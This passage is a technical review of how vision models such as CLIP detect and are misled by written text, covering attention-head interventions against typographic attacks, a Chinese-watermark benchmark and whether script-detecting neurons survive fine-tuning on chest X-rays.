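where $v_j$ is a short vector that the head computes from token *j*. The weights $a_j$ are positive and add up to 1, and they are the head's attention. After a further linear step, the model adds the result to the summary token. The second part of the layer, the MLP, contains ordinary neurons but processes each token separately. The seller's name on the broom photo lies in some of the patches, so it can reach the summary token only through attention heads.

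### A few heads carry the words

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first looked for the layers in which CLIP processes text. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each photo in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. After every layer, they trained two linear classifiers on the summary token, one to predict the object and one to predict the written class. They did this for five models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers. Accuracy for the written class was low in the first half of the network, then rose abruptly and passed 99% at the last layer. Attention usually raised both accuracies, while the MLPs tended to lower them.

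To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photos that had contained almost none. They scored each head by the share of its attention to patches that fell on the text:

$$T = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} a_j(x)}{\sum_{j \in \text{patches}} a_j(x)}$$

If the summary token gives 0.5 of its attention to itself, 0.4 to patches with text and 0.1 to other patches, that photo adds 0.8 to the head's score. In ViT-B, the few heads that scored more than two standard deviations above the average were all in the second half of the network. The written class became easy to predict only after the layers with these heads.

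A head that always attends most to the bottom of a photo would also get a high score, so Hufe and colleagues examined the top-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6, on photos with text in random places. Its total attention to patches distinguished photos with added text from the originals with an AUC of 0.887. The originals themselves formed two groups, and those with higher attention contained incidental writing such as watermarks and copyright notices. This head is the closest known counterpart in a CLIP transformer to the script detectors in ImageNet classifiers, because its total attention to patches is a single number that rises when writing is present.

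To test whether the heads affect the prediction, Hufe and colleagues fixed the summary token's attention to itself at a value α and rescaled its attention to the patches to sum to 1 − α. Raising α reduced the written words' influence on the predicted class, and lowering it increased that influence. The words therefore affect the prediction partly through these heads.

### What happens when the heads are off

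The *Dyslexify* method switches such heads off by setting their contribution to the summary token to zero. It tests the heads in order of score and leaves a head off only if that improves accuracy on photos with added words. It stops when accuracy on ordinary photos has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy with wrong words, before | After | Change on ordinary photos |
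|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | +0.6 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% | 72.2% | −0.2 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% | 75.3% | −0.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% | 68.8% | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% | 78.6% | −0.3 |

ViT-G had the largest gain, 22.06 points. The eight heads in ViT-B are 5.6% of its 144 heads. Hufe and colleagues report shares between 4.5% and 10.1% for the larger models, but their head totals imply 12 heads per layer. These models have 16 per layer, so the true shares are probably smaller.

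Turning the heads off leaves some of the words' influence in place. When Hufe and colleagues left the heads on and blurred all text that a text-recognition program found, ViT-G reached 79.6%, almost 11 points more than with the heads off. The words had not hidden the objects, so most of this gap must come from text that still affected the prediction through other parts of the model. For ViT-bigG, the gap was only about two points.

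A reading test supports the same conclusion. Given a picture of a word and a short list of candidates, ViT-B chose correctly 55.5% of the time before the change and 25.0% after it. ViT-bigG's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 54.5%. Hufe and colleagues therefore advise against using the altered models where reading is useful.

They also tried the method on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L adapted to pictures of skin lesions. On one melanoma collection, misleading written labels lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads selected on a different collection raised it to 81.4%. Recovery was less complete elsewhere. On HAM10k, which has seven diagnoses, the labels lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and the method raised it only to 24.4%.

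A CLIP model can still respond to written words after its developers have adapted it to medical images. Hufe and colleagues do not report the same test for the original model, so it is unclear how much of the sensitivity the adaptation removed. They found that the written class was easier to predict from a related model for X-rays, and suggest this is because X-rays often contain letters, such as an "R" marking the right side.

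### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled photos to test the effect of each head. Its score also shows only which image patches a head attends to, not what the head takes from them. Two papers from a group at the University of Virginia address both limitations.

The first, by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, needs no training. For each head, it draws many random directions *u* and measures how far the head's output points in each of them, $F = o \cdot u$. It then asks how *F* would change if patch *j* received slightly more attention:

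$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j \cdot u - F)$$

Here $s_j$ is the raw score from which the softmax function computes $a_j$. The result is positive if the patch pushes the output towards *u* more than the average token does. Liu and colleagues put text in a strip along one edge of each photo and average the positive values separately over patches with text, $m^+$, and patches without, $m^-$. The head's score is the average of

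$$\frac{m^+}{m^+ + m^-}$$

over all photos and directions. They examined the last fifth of the layers and selected heads that scored more than one standard deviation above the average of their layer. This took 1,280 photos and less than a minute per model.

Liu and colleagues compare the random directions to lottery tickets, a few of which happen to line up with a direction that stands for text. But the score averages over every ticket, including the losing ones. If *u* has *d* independent normal components with variance 1/*d*, the expected positive part for patch *j* is

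$$\frac{a_j\,\lVert v_j - o \rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

This depends on how much attention the patch receives and how much its content differs from the head's output, not on any direction for text. The method is therefore more like Dyslexify's attention score than the lottery comparison suggests. That would also explain why the choice of random directions hardly affected the results.

Liu and colleagues tested the simple score on ImageNet-100 photos, using an image-editing model to add wrong class names in realistic forms, such as street signs and engraved plates. When they moved all of the summary token's attention onto itself in the selected heads (α = 1), the average accuracy of five OpenCLIP models rose from 57.7% to 77.0% on the edited photos and fell from 81.5% to 81.0% on ordinary ones. Dyslexify reached 72.8% on the edited photos when it computed its attention scores from an equally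 small set of photos.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random directions with learned ones. For each attention head, it trains a dictionary of directions on unlabelled ImageNet photos, so that a few entries at a time can reconstruct what the head adds. It then finds the photos that activate each entry most and uses CLIP to measure how similar they are to each other. The photos for a Siamese cat entry are very similar, while those for a writing entry show product labels, book covers and watermarks, which have little in common besides text. A head with a low average similarity, a score called clarity, therefore probably carries text. Computing this score doesn't require adding text to photos.

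Heads with low clarity also tended to score high on the measure from the first paper. Switching them off raised average accuracy on the edited photos to 75.3% and lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by one point. For ViT-bigG, accuracy on ordinary photos fell by 3.3 points, but the drop was only 0.4 points when Liu and colleagues limited switching off a head to photos on which its output was unusually strong.

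They also ran a control that the earlier studies of whole heads lacked. For each model, they switched off 20 random sets of heads, matched in size and layers to the set chosen by clarity. The average effect of the random sets on accuracy with added words ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, while switching off the chosen heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. Every chosen set beat the best random one, which suggests that the choice of heads matters, although the margin for ViT-bigG was only 0.2 points.

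The same control weakens the claim that switching off selected heads helps newer models that answer questions about pictures. Both papers switched off heads in the image encoders of such models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. The first paper called the gains substantial, though most were between one and two points. In the second, switching off a random set of heads in Gemma 3 12B worked as well as switching off the selected set on easy questions (51.8% against 51.7%) and medium ones, and did worse only on hard ones. InternVL3.5 did not improve.

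### Where the studies disagree

All three studies find text-carrying heads in the later layers, but they disagree about which heads carry text. Dyslexify's top head in ViT-B is in the middle of the network, whereas the Virginia group intervened only in the last fifth. Those interventions still removed much of the words' effect, so much of it must pass through the last few layers. When the group scored heads throughout the second half of the network, it found text heads spread fairly evenly in ViT-B/16 but nearly absent from layers 22 to 26 of ViT-H/14.

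Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, report that interventions in early layers work too. They studied the connections between heads and MLPs in ViT-B/32. For each of 13 attack words, they compared photos with and without the word and removed connections one by one, keeping those the attack needed. Subtracting the average change that the word caused along these connections reduced the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on ordinary photos from 57.0% to 55.8%.

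This need not contradict Dyslexify. Hufe and colleagues measured text in the summary token, which receives little information about it before the middle of the network. The patch tokens contain the writing from the start, and Żukowska and colleagues changed those as well. Their correction is also more specific, because they calculated it from chosen words, separately for each patch position, whereas Dyslexify switches off the same heads regardless of the words or their position.

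Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, offer more evidence that the patches hold the text early on. Vision transformers tend to use a few uninformative patches, such as plain background, to store information about the whole image. The tokens for these patches become very large and lose the content of their own patch. Jiang and colleagues found that a few "register neurons" in the early MLPs determine where this happens. They located the text in each photo with text-recognition software and moved the activity of these neurons onto those patches. This lowered the success rate of typographic attacks on OpenAI's CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text (7.6%).

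The intervention changed only about 0.02% of the model's neurons. These neurons normally respond to image patches with little content and do not detect text, so separate software located the text. A large effect on reading therefore does not show that a neuron responds to writing.

### Single units, heads or directions?

Individual neurons in CLIP's transformers seem harder to interpret than unit 768 in DenseNet121. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, describe the model's own units as responding to several unrelated things, judging by the images that activate them most. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on ViT-B/32. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a token *x* as a sum of directions $n_i$ from a large dictionary:

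$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, n_i$$

Most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are close to zero for any one token. Each token has 768 numbers, and the dictionary has 49,152 directions, called features.

Joseph and colleagues looked for text features by comparing photos with and without added words. They selected features whose average strength rose by more than a threshold when words were present, and others that pointed in similar directions. In the last layer, this gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Setting them to zero raised accuracy on three collections of typographic attacks from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. This method does not show what each feature responds to, so some may represent particular words and others writing in general.

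Another dictionary study, *From What to How* (2025), lists examples from ViT-L/14. Component 1149 responds to image captions, and component 9941 responds to the letter "O" and the digit "0". The second is narrower than a script detector, but it seems to depend on shape rather than meaning, unlike the "spider" neuron in convolutional CLIP.

The per-head dictionaries show most clearly that entries can respond to text in general and still prefer particular words. Liu and colleagues added one of 100 words to each of 2,500 photos and looked at the entries that responded to text. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, 69% of these entries had the same word on at least half of their top ten photos, which would almost never happen by chance with 100 words in use.

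The heads themselves are less selective and respond to the look of writing, whether or not it can be read. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled characters, the ranking of heads by their text score hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and changed moderately in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, even a plain border gave a ranking that predicted the effect of switching off each head about as well as real text did, so some of its "text" heads may respond to any conspicuous strip along the edge. In ViT-H/14, rankings from strips without text predicted the effect poorly.

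A head therefore does not represent text along one direction. Liu and colleagues averaged the text directions within each head and used the result to locate patches with writing. The AUC was between 0.37 and 0.65, compared with 0.74 to 0.92 for individual dictionary entries. Directions for different words partly cancel out in the average.

The presence of writing is therefore most visible in the attention of certain heads, and the identity of the words in many directions within those heads' output. Heads also differ in which words they detect. For example, one head in ViT-B/16 picked out the word "cauliflower" in one photo but missed "pot" in another, while a second head did better on "pot". Searching such a model for a single text neuron would miss most of this. But none of these studies tested the MLP neurons of a CLIP transformer with random characters, so single units with a high AUC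 for Latin letters may well exist.

### No tests with Chinese characters

None of these studies tested Chinese characters. The attack words are English, and Hufe and colleagues set theirs in Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial. The result with scrambled characters shows that the heads do not need readable words, which gives some reason to expect that they would also respond to Chinese. This evidence is weak because scrambled characters may still share their size, spacing and stroke width with ordinary English text.

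Researchers could easily use the edge-strip method to test whether the same heads process English words and Chinese characters. They could fill the strips with Chinese characters, score every head again and compare the two rankings. They could then switch off the heads that Dyslexify selected and check whether CLIP still matches a photo of a Chinese sign to a caption that mentions China. If it did, the link between script and region that Goh and colleagues found in convolutional CLIP would depend on different heads from those that process English words.

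## How much do script detectors distort predictions on new images?

A faint Chinese watermark lowers the accuracy of standard ImageNet classifiers by about 6 to 27 percentage points, and CLIP's by about 4 to 5. English words that name the wrong object lower CLIP's accuracy much more. The watermark affects script detectors, which respond to the presence of writing, while the English words mislead CLIP because it also responds to their meaning.

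### ImageNet-W

Li and colleagues used ImageNet-W, a copy of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos with the same Chinese watermark on each, to measure the watermark's effect. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" (捷径) three times across the middle in thin, half-transparent white characters. At font size 36 on a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, the six characters span almost the full width. The watermark looks like those on the carton photos in the training data, but its text is different.

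The benchmark's two main measures are the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes and the carton gap, which is the rise in accuracy on photos of cartons. The carton gap is better evidence that a network uses the watermark as a cue, because if the watermark only disturbed the image, as blur does, cartons should become harder to recognise too.

These are the results for classifiers trained only on ImageNet and for CLIP without further training:

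| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Change with watermark (points) | Net gain in cartons recognised, out of 50 | Rise in average "carton" probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | 20 | 7.56 |
| RegNet | ImageNet | 80.8% | −14.1 | 16 | 3.74 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | 17 | 1.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 81.0% | −6.7 | 13 | 0.73 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | 17 | 0.82 |
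| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 76.5% | −4.4 | 6 | 0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | 6 | 0.03 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | 8 | 0.03 |
| CLIP ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 76.6% | −3.8 | 6 | 0.02 |

ResNet-50's accuracy drops from 76.1% to 49.4%. Li and colleagues also report an average loss of 10.7 points over a main selection of 19 models, some of them fine-tuned or linear-probed. Seven of the 19 are versions of ResNet-50, which lost 19 points on average, while the other 12 lost about 6. The 10.7-point average depends a lot on how many ResNet-50s the selection includes. Over all 32 models in the paper's appendix, the average loss is about 9 points.

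### Does CLIP associate the watermark with cartons?

Each of the 50 carton photos counts for two percentage points, so CLIP's carton gap of 12 to 16 points is a net gain of only six to eight photos. If six photos changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If eight improved and two got worse, the chance would be 11%. Li and colleagues report only the net gain, not how many photos changed in each direction. All four CLIP models improved, but they were tested on the same 50 photos, so their results are not four independent tests.

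Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photos for the same classes. The overall losses were similar, at 26.1 points for ResNet-50 and 4.4 to 5.9 for CLIP. ImageNetV2 has only ten carton photos. Two of the CLIP models recognised no more of them with the watermark than without it, and the other two recognised two and three more. The average probability of "carton" on these photos rose for all four CLIP models, by 4 to 19 points.

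CLIP probably associates the watermark with cartons, but the evidence is weakest for OpenAI's model. On the original 50 carton photos, its average "carton" probability rose by only 1.75 points, compared with 6 to 14 for the models trained on LAION. This difference would make sense if the association came from the watermarked cartons in LAION.

### What else causes the loss?

For ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" over all photos rises by 7.56 points, while accuracy falls by 26.7 points. The published figures do not show how much of this loss comes from photos misclassified as cartons, because a class can rank first with a low probability. If the whole loss came from such photos, their average "carton" probability could be at most about 0.28 (7.56 divided by 26.7), which is low for a top-ranked class but possible.

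Nearly all of the loss in OpenAI's CLIP must have causes other than wrong "carton" predictions. The same calculation for CLIP gives 0.01 divided by 4.4, or about 0.002. The top class among 1,000 always has a probability of at least 0.001, so for "carton" predictions to explain the loss, CLIP would have to give all classes almost equal probability whenever it predicted "carton".

One possible cause is that the characters cover part of the object or break up its outline. Another is that the watermark raises the scores of other classes. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* notes that several ImageNet classes have training photos with Chinese watermarks, and the logits for "broom", "apron" and "safe" also respond to Chinese characters. The watermark can also lower the score of the correct class, since Bykov and colleagues found logits that fall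 when Chinese characters appear.

Counting the classes that ResNet-50 and CLIP choose instead would help to separate these causes. The networks should mostly mistake a sparrow for another small bird if the problem is that the object is covered, but for a broom or an apron if they have learned to use watermarks. Li and colleagues report only the probability of "carton".

### Other texts and scripts

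Li and colleagues also tried other texts on ResNet-50:

| Text | Overall loss (points) | Net gain in cartons recognised, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese "shortcut", three times | 26.6 | 20 |
| Chinese numerals one to six | 6.1 | 11 |
| Korean "shortcut", twice | 12.3 | 17 |
| Japanese "shortcut" | 2.7 | 9 |
| English "shortcut" | 6.4 | 4 |
| "abcdefghijkl" | 5.5 | 2 |
| Arabic "shortcut" | 7.8 | 2 |

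The first text was chosen for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect. The 26.7-point loss is therefore the worst among the texts tried, and a typical Chinese watermark may cause a smaller loss.

The shapes of the characters in a watermark strongly affect how much accuracy ResNet-50 loses. The numerals and the main watermark both consist of six Chinese characters, but the numerals reduce accuracy less than a quarter as much. The numerals have 19 strokes in total, compared with 57 for the main watermark, and Li and colleagues suspect that the simpler shapes explain the smaller effect. They still conclude that the presence of a watermark matters, not its content, which is right in the sense that ResNet-50 does not need to understand the text.

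The scripts differ more clearly in how many "carton" predictions they add than in overall loss. Chinese, Korean and Japanese text adds 9 to 20, while Latin and Arabic text adds 2 to 4. Katakana, the Japanese script in the test, has the smallest overall loss but still adds more than twice as many as the English word. Almost any text disturbs ResNet-50 somewhat, but mainly East Asian text makes it predict "carton". Korean text adds only three fewer than Chinese, which suggests that the network responds to dense, square characters in general. However, Li and colleagues tested only one or two strings per script, and only on this network.

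### Newer backbones

The models in the ImageNet-W study date from 2022 or earlier. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, adapted the test to newer backbones, but used English class names instead of the Chinese word. They trained small classifiers for ten ImageNet classes on frozen features from three models: OpenAI's CLIP, SigLIP 2 (a more recent model that also learns from captions) and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. To make the classifiers sensitive to watermarks, they wrote the correct class name on every training photo. They then tested them with wrong names:

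| Photo | Watermark | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "husky" | −42 points | −16 | 0 |
| Goldfish | "church" | −24 | −12 | 0 |

The test measures reading, because every training photo had a watermark and only the word in it, not its presence, gave a clue to the class. DINOv2's zeros suggest that a small classifier can get little information about such words from DINOv2's features. They do not show how DINOv2 would respond to a Chinese watermark after training on ImageNet's carton photos.

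The losses for CLIP and SigLIP 2 are not typical either. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose these two pairs because the watermark did a lot of harm. Each figure is based on 50 photos.

### Words that name the wrong object

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with real handwriting. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". The 1,162 photos include 660 kinds of object and 206 words. For comparison, the researchers made a second version of each photo, with the writing covered in the note's colour. The note is in both versions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the writing.

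Each model had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-like models, average accuracy was 26 points lower when the image included a note with the word on it. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1% to 40.1%, so it chose the word more often than the object. Larger notes reduced accuracy more. Models with smaller image patches were also easier to mislead on average, perhaps because smaller patches capture letters in more detail.

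These losses are not directly comparable with those on ImageNet-W. In SCAM, the written word is always one of only two possible answers, so a model can easily choose it, whereas the watermark in ImageNet-W does not name any of the 1,000 classes.

Westerhoff and colleagues also replaced the handwriting with digital text and found an average loss of 36 points. Digital text was clearly more effective than handwriting against these models, although the paper describes it as just as effective. It succeeded on about 95% of the photos where handwriting did, and on many others. Tests with digital text are therefore a good guide to which photos are vulnerable, but they exaggerate the harm from handwriting.

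Accuracy on the handwritten notes varied widely with training data, from 68% to 92% among ViT-B/16 models. A model trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%, but one trained only on the image-caption pairs from it that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches scored 71.2%. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that such a filter favours captions that repeat the text in an image. High accuracy in this test can also mean that a model is bad at reading text. For example, a model trained on the smaller of two versions of the DataComp collection scored 80.1%, while one trained on the larger version scored 68.4%.

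The LLaVA models, which answer questions about pictures, all use the same OpenAI encoder. On its own, this encoder identified the object in only 33.9% of the photos with handwriting. LLaVA reached 58.4% with a language model of seven billion parameters and 84.9% with one of 34 billion, so the encoder's output must still contain a lot of information about the object. Two stronger systems from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, lost only about 3 and 8 points.

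### Errors that lead to actions

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested how written words affect a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and take it to a given place. They put stickers with the object's name elsewhere in the home. If CLIP matched the part of the camera image containing a sticker closely enough to the name, the robot stored the wrong label in its three-dimensional map. The label stayed after the sticker was out of view, and in some runs the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object.

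The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 runs (67.8%). The pretrained robot failed most of the 1,199 available tasks even without stickers, so the researchers counted only runs in which they could attribute a failure to the attack. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 80%.

The robot's original software labels objects with a different system, which Iranmanesh and Liu consider immune to written words, so they added CLIP to expose the robot to the attack. The study therefore shows how one misread label can lead to a wrong action, but it doesn't measure how often existing household robots would make this mistake.

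### Harm by presence and harm by meaning

If only the presence of writing misleads a model, random characters should cause as many errors as a real word that looks similar, and the model should wrongly predict classes that had writing in their training photos. If the word's meaning misleads it, the model should predict the object that the word names.

Liu and colleagues measured these errors by recording how often five OpenCLIP models answered with the written class name. On photos edited to include a wrong class name, the models gave the written name 34.0% of the time and another wrong answer about 8% of the time. About four fifths of the errors therefore matched the written word, which a detector that responds equally to all writing could not explain.

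A ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B was evaluated on both this test and ImageNet-W. The Chinese watermark in ImageNet-W lowered its accuracy by only 3.6 points, but in this test the model predicted the written name for 36.9% of the edited photos. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the tests differ in the number of classes and in the size and style of the text. Still, the meaning of the text seems to be a larger problem for this model than the presence of Chinese script.

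According to *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), CLIP treated two photos of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a textual logo in the corner. Adding a logo to every image in a set of truck photos lowered CLIP's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. This case is harder to classify because CLIP may recognise the particular logo, not just the presence of writing, without connecting it to any meaning.

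Researchers could separate the two kinds of harm by testing each photo in three versions: without text, with scrambled characters and with a wrong name of similar appearance. If *A* is the accuracy on each version, then

$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{wrong}} = (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{scrambled}}) + (A_{\text{scrambled}} - A_{\text{wrong}})$$

The first bracket measures the harm caused by the text's presence, including by covering part of the object, and the second measures the harm caused by its meaning. A fourth version of the image with the object's correct name written on it would be a useful check. The correct name should help a model that reads, but a pure script detector would do as much harm as before.

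### Which neurons are responsible?

Nobody has yet traced the losses on ImageNet-W to particular neurons. Li and colleagues' heatmaps show that ResNet-50 shifts its attention to the watermark, but not which neurons cause the error. Bykov and colleagues suggest that the logits sensitive to Chinese characters could explain the average loss. That is plausible, but logits are the network's outputs, so they do not identify the features that produce the change. The best-documented detectors of Chinese characters, units 154 and 768, are in ResNet18 and DenseNet121, which Li and colleagues did not test.

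The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make. Let $\Delta f_k$ be the change in feature neuron *k* when the watermark is added to a photo of class *c*. The lead of "carton" over the correct class then changes by

$$\sum_k (w_{\text{carton},k} - w_{ck})\,\Delta f_k$$

Each term is the exact contribution of one neuron. Suppose the correct class leads "carton" by 4 on the original photo, and the watermark shifts the difference by 6 towards "carton", with 5 of that coming from a single neuron. "Carton" now leads by 2, but resetting that neuron to its value on the original photo would put the correct class back ahead by 3. Repeating this for every photo would show how much of the 26.7-point loss a few script detectors can explain, and the same sum with other classes in place of "carton" would cover the remaining errors.

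Researchers have traced much of the harm from typographic attacks on CLIP to attention heads. In the experiment with edited photos, switching off the heads that Liu and colleagues selected reduced the share of answers that matched the written name from 34.0% to 10.1%. A more detailed test used ViT-H/14 and RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 photos of objects with misleading words. With all heads on, the model answered with the written word 42.0% of the time. This fell to 27.1% with four heads off and about 15% with 15 off, and was still 14.0% with 24 off.

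## What happened to the script detectors when a network was retrained on chest X-rays?

After Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned the whole DenseNet121 network on chest X-rays, unit 427 still detected Latin letters, with its AUC falling from 0.84 to 0.81, and unit 768 still detected Chinese characters. This appears to be the only experiment that has tested whether script detectors survive fine-tuning. It covered two neurons in one network and did not test whether either affects the network's diagnoses.

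### The CheXpert experiment

CheXpert is a public collection of chest X-rays, with 224,316 images for training, 200 for validation and 500 for testing. The task is to predict which of several conditions, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, each X-ray shows. The best method at the time combined five DenseNet121 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CheXpert. Bykov and colleagues trained a single DenseNet121 in the same way, on X-rays reduced to 256 by 256 pixels.

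The method trains the network to maximise the AUC of its scores for each condition. AUC changes only when two X-rays swap places in the ranking, so a small change to the weights often has no effect on it. The method therefore uses a smooth substitute that small weight changes can improve. The network reached an AUC of 0.879 on the validation X-rays, so it learned the new task.

Bykov and colleagues then repeated their test with random characters on ImageNet photos. With 998 photos in each group, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.01. Unit 427's AUC fell by 0.03, which is probably too much to be explained by the choice of photos alone, but the unit still detected Latin letters almost as well as before.

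For unit 768, the paper shows the result as a curve and describes the AUC as still high but gives no number in the text, so it is hard to tell which of the two detectors changed more.

They also ran DORA on the fine-tuned network, and both units were still outliers. They do not state the cut-off for this second search. With the 3.5% cut-off that first revealed unit 427, DORA flags 35 of the 1,024 neurons. If fine-tuning had randomly reshuffled which neurons are outliers, the chance of finding both units among the 35 would be about 0.1%. So the units probably kept much of what set them apart from the rest of the layer.

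### Detecting text and relying on it

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the Clever Hans effect persisted after fine-tuning. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the network could still detect writing. A Clever Hans effect also requires the network's predictions to depend on the writing, which they did not test. The new logits for medical conditions may give unit 427 little or no weight.

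The test images were also ordinary photos, although the fine-tuned network is meant for X-rays. DenseNet121 rescales its activations using averages from its training images, and after fine-tuning these averages normally come from X-rays. Photos are therefore unusual inputs for the new network, and its neurons may behave differently on them than on X-rays. The added text was seven characters at font size 30, while a typical marker on an X-ray is a single letter in a corner. If that letter is 1.5 centimetres high on an X-ray 40 centimetres wide, it is only about ten pixels high after the image is reduced to 256 pixels wide, and Unit 427 might not respond to it.

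There are also no figures for how much the average neuron changed. Earlier research suggests that the last layers change most. *Transfusion* (2019) reports significant changes in the later layers of networks fine-tuned on medical images, and *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that networks mainly reuse features from layers close to the input. It is therefore somewhat surprising that two detectors survived in the last feature layer. But if most neurons changed very little in this training run, survival would not distinguish script detectors from other neurons. This comparison matters less to a hospital, which mainly needs to know whether the detectors are still there.

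Two neurons from a single training run are also a small sample. A different learning rate, a longer run or another random order of the X-rays could have given a different result. Bykov and colleagues had found eight neighbours of the two units that respond to writing, three for Latin and five for Chinese, but they do not report what happened to these neighbours. Nor did they fine-tune ResNet18 or MobileNetV2, in which they had found more detectors of Chinese characters.

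### Letters on X-rays

Unit 427 may have survived because it was useful for the new task. The letters on X-rays are most often an "L" or "R" marking the patient's left or right side. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* explains that these markers are a legal requirement, because the body is too symmetrical for doctors to tell the sides apart reliably, and some people's organs are mirrored. In one case, doctors opened the wrong side of a premature baby's chest because the X-ray had no marker, and the baby died.

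The style of a side marker, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, can reveal where an X-ray comes from, although it does not show whether the patient is ill. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a DenseNet121 pretrained on ImageNet to recognise which of three hospital systems had taken an X-ray. It was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from two of the systems and for 96% from the third. Heatmaps showed that the side markers were particularly influential.

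But the network did not need the markers. Zech and colleagues examined the 49 cells of its last activation maps for 100 X-rays from one hospital. On average, about 36 of the cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This may overstate how much information the rest of the X-ray contains, because each cell also receives information from outside its own region, which could include a marker in the corner.

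Recognising the hospital can help a network predict disease. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking X-rays from both places by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both reached 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals separately.

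CheXpert's X-rays all come from Stanford Hospital, so a network trained on them gains nothing from telling hospitals apart. But text on X-rays can also help predict disease within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, portable X-rays from the emergency department had distinctive text giving the side and the type of scanner, while those from the wards came from another manufacturer's machines. The share with pneumonia was 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% on the wards. If CheXpert has similar patterns, a neuron that detects letters would help with diagnosis, and fine-tuning would tend to preserve it.

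DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether markers affect a diagnosis. They fine-tuned all the weights of an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet121 to detect COVID-19. The positive X-rays came mostly from websites and figures in scientific publications, and the negative ones came from the NIH, so the two groups had different styles of marker. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and, as a control, swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

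The swap lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive X-ray, which divides the odds by about 280. It raised the log-odds by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million. None of the 1,000 random patches lowered the positive X-ray's score as much, and only four raised the negative one's score as much. These figures come from a single pair of X-rays in a dataset where the source of an image revealed the diagnosis, so markers probably have much less influence in CheXpert. The experiment still shows that this type of network, after full fine-tuning, can base a diagnosis largely on a marker.

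DeGrave and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the 1,024 features of a frozen ImageNet DenseNet121, the same kind of feature layer that contains units 427 and 768. Like the fine-tuned network, it did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. ImageNet features can therefore support shortcuts on X-rays even without fine-tuning. But the patient's position and the image borders also differed between the two groups, so this result does not show that text detectors were responsible.

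*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports similar evidence from a simpler task, recognising the direction from which a frontal X-ray was taken. Networks trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text, while networks trained on images without text did well on other images without it. The networks evidently used the text when it was available, although they could have learned the task without it.

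### Why unit 768 is better evidence of persistence

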